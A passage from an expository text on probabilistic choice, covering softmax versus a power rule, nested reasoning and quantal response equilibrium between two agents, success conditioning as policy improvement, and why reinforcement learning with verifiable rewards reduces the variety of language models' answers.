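Tolpin and Dobkin object to treating random choices as failures to maximise. They argue that calling softmax behaviour "approximately optimal" implies that there is some better behaviour the agent fails to achieve. But Alice may go to the first bar 55% of the time because she sometimes wants loud music and company and sometimes wants to read in peace. They think it is contradictory to call her choices suboptimal based on rewards that we made up for her.

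Tolpin and Dobkin consider a separate theory of softmax-optimal behaviour unnecessary, because ordinary probabilities can express the same preferences. They argue that treating softmax choice as itself optimal would make softmax a law of nature, with hidden rewards that we can observe only through it.

Their alternative describes Alice with two probabilities. One is p, the probability that she goes to the first bar when she isn't thinking about Bob, here 0.55. The other is m, the probability that she would go to Bob's bar if she knew his plans and had no preference between the bars. If she believes that Bob goes to the first bar with probability b, stochastic conditioning gives

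log-odds of the first bar = ln(p/(1 − p)) + (2b − 1) × ln(m/(1 − m)).

With m = 0.9 and b = 0.55, she goes to the first bar 60% of the time. Her choice rule is exactly softmax over expected utility, with p as the action prior, a utility of 1 for meeting Bob, and β = ln(m/(1 − m)), or about 2.2. The two theories therefore predict the same choices and differ only in how the numbers are interpreted.

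The alternative requires us to know m, which describes a situation that Alice isn't in. We might estimate m from evenings when Bob has his phone and tells her where he is going. The alternative also requires that she would not always join him. If she would, m is 1, the log-odds become infinite, and she always goes to the bar he is more likely to visit. The theory therefore can't describe someone who knows exactly what she wants but sometimes chooses badly.

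For this reason, their argument is more convincing for tastes than for mistakes. Bob may well want varied breakfasts. But many people who matched in the cups game later agreed that another strategy would earn more, which suggests they had not been choosing their favourite mixture of guesses.

### Two people who want to meet

Observers can use a model of choice to predict people who are also predicting them. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob each initially favour the first bar with probability 0.55. Alice imagines going to a bar k times, with Bob's location drawn anew each time, and requires that they meet every time. Bob reasons about Alice in the same way.

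Let L(d) be the log-odds that either of them goes to the first bar after d levels of reasoning. Someone at level d assumes that the other person is at level d − 1, so each supposed meeting adds L(d − 1) to their initial log-odds:

L(d) = L(0) + k × L(d − 1) = L(0) × (1 + k + k² + … + k^d).

Here L(0) is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The table shows the probability of going to the first bar.

| Levels of reasoning | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
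|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 60% | 65% |
| 2 | 59% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 60% | 77% | over 99.99% |
| No limit | 60% | 100% | 100% |

At k = 2, two levels of reasoning raise their chance of meeting from 50.5% to 68%. If k is at least 1, any shared initial preference approaches certainty as they reason through more levels. This happens even if the bar they favour is the worse one, because only meeting counts as a success. If neither had an initial preference, their chance of meeting would stay at 50% however many levels they used.

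Alice and Bob don't need to favour the same bar at first. If Alice starts with a 75% chance of choosing the first bar and Bob with a 45% chance, one level of reasoning at k = 1 brings both to 71%. Tolpin and Dobkin simulated the same starting preferences with their model, and both players ended up going to the first bar more often than the second.

A player may also have to allow for the other's false beliefs. Kjellerstrand's *Guessing game (Church) in Racket Gamble* calculates the choices in a game devised by Stuhlmüller and Goodman. Two players each name a number from 0 to 9 and win if the numbers add up to 13. The second player hears the first player's number but wrongly believes that any total above 8 wins, and the first player knows this. If the first player says 4, the second picks at random from 5 to 9 and has a one in five chance of saying 9, which wins. If the first player says 9,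 the second picks at random from 0 to 9 and has a one in ten chance of saying 4, the winning number.

The best opening number is therefore 4, but with one supposed success, the first player says it only 24% of the time. The power rule raises this to 57% at k = 5 and 83% at k = 10. Raising the second player's k would have no effect, because that player already expects every number they consider to win. Until someone corrects the false belief, the players win at most 20% of the time, however carefully they both choose.

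Programs that nest one inference inside another can be slow because each level may run the level below many times. Stuhlmüller addresses this in his thesis with an algorithm that stores and reuses the results of repeated calculations.

### Quantal response equilibrium

After two levels of reasoning at k = 2, Alice and Bob each go to the first bar 80% of the time but expect the other to do so only 65% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player also chooses noisily, usually by softmax, but has correct beliefs about how often the other makes each choice. The equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that if both players respond to these probabilities, they produce the same probabilities again.

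For softmax over expected utility, with a utility of 1 for meeting, the equilibrium satisfies

L = L(0) + β × (2P − 1),

where P is the probability of the first bar and L its log-odds. With β at 2.2, as in Tolpin and Dobkin's model with m = 0.9, P is about 85%. Their simulated players also approach a limit below 100% as they reason more deeply. Going to the first bar can never be worth more than one meeting, so the push towards it is limited to β. Under the power rule there is no such limit, because the logarithm of the success probability at the second bar keeps falling as the other person becomes less likely to go there.

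Replacing softmax with the power rule gives L = L(0) + k × L, so L = L(0)/(1 − k). At k = 0.5, this gives 60%, the value that the nested reasoning approaches. At k = 2, it gives 45%. If each expected the other to go to the first bar exactly 45% of the time, both would do so, but any small change in these expectations would grow with each round of reasoning. Always going to the first bar and always going to the second are also equilibria at k = 2. The equilibrium condition doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs, but the nested reasoning leads to the first bar because it starts from 55%.

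When two people want to avoid each other, an equilibrium can exist that nested reasoning never reaches. The recursion becomes L(d) = L(0) − k × L(d − 1). At k = 2, the probability of going to the first bar is 55%, 45%, 65%, 27% and 90% at successive levels, swinging further each time. The two would be in equilibrium if each went there with probability 52%. Tolpin and Dobkin find similar swings when their players strongly dislike each other. They suggest that we could see this as a flaw in the algorithm or as a sign that rational behaviour is not always stable.

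*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that a quantal response equilibrium depends only on the ratio of payoffs to noise, so an observer who assumes the wrong noise level will infer payoffs of the wrong size. When players use nested reasoning, the observer also doesn't know how many levels they use. Two levels at k = 1 and one level at k = 2 both triple the initial log-odds, so someone who sees Alice go to the first bar 65% of the time cannot tell which of the two produced her choice.

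## Learning by imitating one's own successes

Sally can use a record of her choices to choose better, just as an observer can use it to work out what she wants. Suppose she has pressed the buttons of her original machine at random on many visits. If she keeps only the visits that ended with a cookie and copies how often she pressed each button on them, she will press b 90% of the time. Her earlier program reached the same figure by simulating the machine. Here the successes are real, so she doesn't need to know how the machine works.

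In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) calls this method success conditioning and notes that it has several names in AI research. Developers of language models have a model write many answers, keep the ones that score well and train the model to imitate them. A method called STaR keeps a model's written reasoning whenever it leads to a correct answer, and the makers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used the same kind of filter to stabilise its training. Other researchers train language models on calls to outside tools that improved their predictions, or robots on practice attempts that an automatic detector marked as successful. Decision Transformers learn from recorded behaviour to predict which actions preceded a given total reward, then choose actions by predicting which ones would precede a high total.

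### What one round achieves

Let π0(a|s) be the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s while it is recording. Q(s,a) is the probability that it eventually succeeds if it takes a and then carries on as usual, and V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions it might take. By Bayes' rule, a learner that imitates its successes perfectly will follow the policy

π+(a|s) = π0(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s).

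For a single choice, this is the power rule with k = 1.

Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every situation. The first is the relative advantage, which is the average of Q(s,a) − V(s) under the new policy, divided by V(s). The second is the size of the policy change, measured by the chi-squared divergence, Σ (π+ − π0)² / π0. The third is the squared coefficient of variation of the success probabilities, which is their variance under the old policy divided by V(s)². For Sally, V is 0.5 and the two success probabilities are each 0.4 away from it, so all three quantities equal 0.64.

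| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4) / 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Size of the change | (0.9 − 0.5)² / 0.5 + (0.1 − 0.5)² / 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Squared coefficient of variation | 0.4² / 0.5² | 0.64 |

Her success rate therefore rises by 64%, from 0.50 to 0.82. The three are equal because imitation changes each action's probability by the same percentage by which its success probability differs from the average. In a task with several steps, the improvement from any situation is at least this large, because the learner's later choices improve too.

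Imitating successes also solves an optimisation problem, although users of the method don't have to formulate it. Russo shows that it gives the largest first-order improvement in the success rate for a limited chi-squared change in policy, where "first-order" means ignoring how the new policy changes which situations the learner meets. The limit is the average squared coefficient of variation, with each situation weighted by how often successful episodes pass through it. If Sally presses b with probability p, the size of the change is 4 × (p − 0.5)², so she can raise p to 0.9 if the limit is 0.64.

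A probability matcher can therefore be described as maximising its success rate within a chi-squared limit. The earlier derivation with a Kullback–Leibler penalty produced the same choices for an agent that valued the logarithm of its success probability, so we can't tell from the choices alone which description is right. But the chi-squared limit depends on the success probabilities themselves, and would be only 0.0001 if they were 0.495 and 0.505, so it is hardly a fixed limit that Sally brings to the machine.

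Russo uses those two probabilities to show how little one round can help. A learner that starts by choosing each action half the time will choose the better one 50.5% of the time after one round. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, when the best possible rate is 0.505, closing 1% of the gap. For Sally, one round closes 80% of the gap. With two actions and an even start, one round always closes (q1 − q2)/(q1 + q2) of the gap.

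Progress is also slow when the better action is rare. If Sally had pressed b on only 1% of her visits, one round would raise this to 8.3%. The chi-squared measure heavily penalises moves towards rare actions. A change from 1% to 50% scores about 24, compared with 1 for a change from 50% to 100%.

Russo sees this caution as a strength, because exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. When it fails, it barely changes the policy, and developers can detect this by comparing the old and new policies without running new attempts. A learner with limited data doesn't have this guarantee, because in 500 successes, chance alone typically moves an action's share by about 2.2 percentage points, over four times the half-point shift in the example.

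### Repeating the rounds

Suppose Sally records another set of visits while pressing b 90% of the time, then imitates her successes again. She then presses b 98.8% of the time, the same rate as when she conditions on two supposed successes. Each exact round multiplies an action's probability by its success probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so k rounds of a single choice give the power rule, with π0 as the action prior.

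Russo left the long-run effect of repeated rounds as an open question. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that for a single choice, the success rate comes within ε of the best after a number of rounds no greater than the smaller of

ln((1 − D) / (D × ε)) / ln(E) and ln(1/D) / ε,

rounded up. D is the initial probability of choosing a best action, and E is the best success probability divided by the second best. For Russo's two actions and ε = 0.001, this guarantees success within 346 rounds, though 110 are actually enough. The second expression is useful when two actions are so close that the first becomes enormous.

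Spreading the successes over several rounds takes far fewer attempts than requiring them all at once. With success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a program that requires ten successes in a row needs an average of 325 proposals for every decision. A learner that trains for ten rounds needs only one success at a time, so it can keep at least half of its attempts in each round. Its policy retains what it learned in earlier rounds, and after training it can make each decision without simulation. An agent that chooses as if k = 10 may therefore do very little computation when it chooses.

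Real successes also provide information that imagined ones don't. Take the earlier choice between an established medicine that cures half of all patients and a new one that might cure either 90% or 10%. A doctor who imagines ten successes, drawing a new cure rate each time, prescribes the new medicine 2% of the time. After ten rounds of treating real patients and imitating the choices that led to cures, a doctor prescribes it 99.7% of the time if it really cures 90%, and almost never if it cures 10%.

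### Tasks with several steps

When success depends on several actions, each round changes the value of the earlier ones. Brun and Sun give the policy after k rounds as

π_k(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) × Q_0(s,a) × Q_1(s,a) × … × Q_(k−1)(s,a),

where Q_j(s,a) is the success probability of action a if the learner follows its policy from round j afterwards. In a single choice, all these factors equal q(a). With several steps, they can rise from round to round as the later choices improve.

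In the earlier T-maze, applying the power rule to the first turn alone made the rat turn left only 31% of the time at k = 10, because its second turn stayed random, but a rat that imitates its successes for ten rounds turns left 76% of the time. After one round, it favours the cheese at the second junction, which raises the value of turning left to 0.83, compared with 0.82 for turning right. Since the maze itself is not random, the power rule still holds for complete routes, but not for the first turn alone.

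Brun and Sun prove that exact rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the learner initially takes with nonzero probability. The main condition is that the learner initially has some chance of success in every situation. They note that Štrupl and colleagues had proved a similar result for reward-weighted regression, which makes the same updates. But convergence can be slow. When later rewards count for less than immediate ones, the number of rounds guaranteed to be enough grows as a power of 1/ε, and for some problems the exponent is very large.

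This guarantee does not extend to Solway and Botvinick's procedure, which failed in a maze where turning right succeeded 90% of the time and turning left led to a choice between one perfect move and nine useless ones. Their agent updated its plan for the left side using all assumed rewards, most of which came from the right and were irrelevant to the left. Success conditioning updates each situation using only the episodes that reach it. After one round, the learner goes left only 10% of the time but always picks the perfect move when it does. Left becomes the more likely turn from round 22.

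### Luck in successful episodes

A record of successes contains good luck as well as good choices, and the learner can imitate only the choices. Sally got a cookie on every visit she kept in her record, but when she imitates her choices on those visits, she gets one only 82% of the time.

Luck also affects which situations the record contains. Suppose a courier finds the main road clear on half of all days, and delivers on time on 90% of clear days and 10% of blocked ones. The road was clear on 90% of the successful days but will be clear on only half of future days. This mismatch does no harm if the courier learns perfectly, because the new policy treats clear and blocked days separately. But a courier who learns imperfectly may make many mistakes on blocked days, since only a tenth of the training examples come from them.

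Russo proves that imperfect imitation changes the success rate by at most √(M × Δ / 2). Here Δ is the extra prediction error on successful episodes, and M is the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often the perfect imitator meets a situation to how often it appears in those episodes. For the courier, M is 5, because blocked days make up 50% of future days and 10% of successful ones. For a language model writing text, M is 1, because each chosen word is added to the text and no random event comes between one choice and the next.

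### Replacing success with a threshold

Many tasks produce a return, or total reward, rather than a success or failure. Russo describes a faithful way to convert returns between 0 and 1 into successes by labelling each episode a success with a probability equal to its return. This is the weighted coin toss from the earlier money example. In practice, researchers often instead count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold, which can help or do serious damage.

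The table shows both methods applied to the choice between a certain $36, with a utility of 0.6, and a 50% chance of $100. The learner starts by choosing each option half the time and trains for one round.

| What counts as a success | Chance of taking the $36 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.550 |
| Weighted coin toss | 54.5% | 0.555 |
| Utility above 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.567 |
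| Utility above 0.7 | 0% | 0.500 |

A threshold of 0.5 helps because the $36 always passes and the gamble passes half the time, which exaggerates the difference between the options. With a threshold of 0.7, only the gamble can pass. Russo gives the first-order gain from a threshold, relative to the faithful gain, as the ratio of the coefficients of variation of the two sets of success probabilities times their correlation. This is 3.7 × 1 for the 0.5 threshold and 11 × −1 for the 0.7 threshold.

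In a larger example by Russo, one option nearly always pays about 0.9, while 99 others pay 0.5 on average but mostly give amounts near 0 or 1. Starting from a uniform choice, one faithful round raises the average return only from 0.504 to 0.507. Moderately high thresholds do better, because the reliable option usually passes them and the others mostly don't. But a threshold of 0.99 makes the learner worse, because the reliable option exceeds it only about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for a typical volatile one.

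More rounds make the learner more likely to choose whichever action passes the threshold most often, even if another action has a higher expected utility, so they cannot correct a bad threshold. Drawing a new threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode, as with the random targets described earlier, would solve the problem.

### Why trained models lose variety

When a checker marks a language model's complete answers as right or wrong, each answer has a success probability of 1 or 0, which stays the same when raised to a higher power. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example in which a model produces three right answers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones with 0.25 each. One exact round raises the probabilities of the right answers to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 and removes the wrong ones, and further rounds have no effect.

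In practice, training often makes a model's answers less varied. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt. But the original model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

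This may happen because the model learns from small samples. It would not result from a larger k in the power rule, which would leave the right answers in their original proportions. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated a learner with two groups of equally good answers, using 8, 16 or 32 samples per update. By chance, one group appears more often, receives more reinforcement and then appears more often still. In 92.4% of 900 runs, a group became so rare that its expected number of samples per update fell below one. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within 200 further updates.

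Li and colleagues also tested a remedy on real models. It stores varied correct answers from the original model and trains on them again if they become less likely. The smaller model's average chance of solving a maths problem in eight attempts was 46.9% with the remedy and 45.4% under GRPO, while first-attempt accuracy was almost unchanged. Penalising distance from the original model is another way to preserve variety, but *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that stronger penalties reduced the chance of success in eight attempts.

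Variety can also disappear because a model cannot represent the ideal mixture of answers exactly. Dymetman compares a model that is right 93% of the time and keeps its right answers in their original proportions with one that is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. If the training objective subtracts 1/β for each unit of divergence from the original model, as in the earlier derivation of softmax, the second model scores higher once β exceeds about 16. Kruszewski and colleagues reduced this problem with a training objective that penalises a model more for leaving out right answers. Their most varied version had the highest chance of finding a proof in 256 attempts, but was less accurate on its first attempt than the GRPO-trained model.

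The number of training rounds therefore doesn't reliably indicate how strongly these systems have been optimised. If the penalty is always measured against the original model, extra rounds may stop having any effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that repeated GRPO updates can settle at a fixed success rate above the original model's. The starting point of each round also matters. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), a small model generated new correct answers in each of three rounds, but training on them restarted from the original model each time. The resulting model performed worse than one trained with PPO, another reinforcement learning method, and shifted more slowly towards a single style of answer.

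### Sharpening without checking for success

Another method makes a language model more decisive without checking its answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the model's probability of each complete answer to a power α, then samples answers in proportion to the results. The formula looks like the power rule, but it sharpens the action prior instead of the success probability. At α = 4, the walker who habitually takes an umbrella one time in five would take it only 0.4% of the time, even though taking it is the better choice. Under the power rule with k = 4, the walker would take it 38% of the time.

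The method can therefore help only if the model already tends to give right answers higher probability than wrong ones. Karan and Du report that it improved reasoning nearly as much as reinforcement learning, and sometimes more, without the loss of variety.

They also show that sharpening whole answers differs from sharpening each word as the model writes it. Suppose a model can write "ab", "ba" or "bb", with relative weights of 8, 5 and 5. Squaring the weights of the whole answers gives 64, 25 and 25, so the model starts with "a" 56% of the time. If we sharpen the first letter alone, the weights are 8² for "a" and (5 + 5)² for "b", so the model starts with "a" only 39% of the time. The same difference arises for the T-maze rat between repeating its inference over whole routes and repeating it over the first turn alone.

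Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing methods do not produce the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computing. Writing several answers with word-by-word sharpening and keeping the most probable one gave most of those methods' benefit. They then trained models to match the distribution more closely at α = 4. One model's accuracy on competition maths problems rose to 78.4%, from 75.4% with word-by-word sharpening. A weaker model scored 43.6%, below its 46.6% with one of the inexact methods. A third ended up giving very short answers, which tend to have higher probabilities because they contain fewer words.

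When the first of these models had many attempts at each problem, Talwar and colleagues found that sharpening with a power of 1.5 increased its chance of solving a problem at least once, while higher powers reduced that chance.
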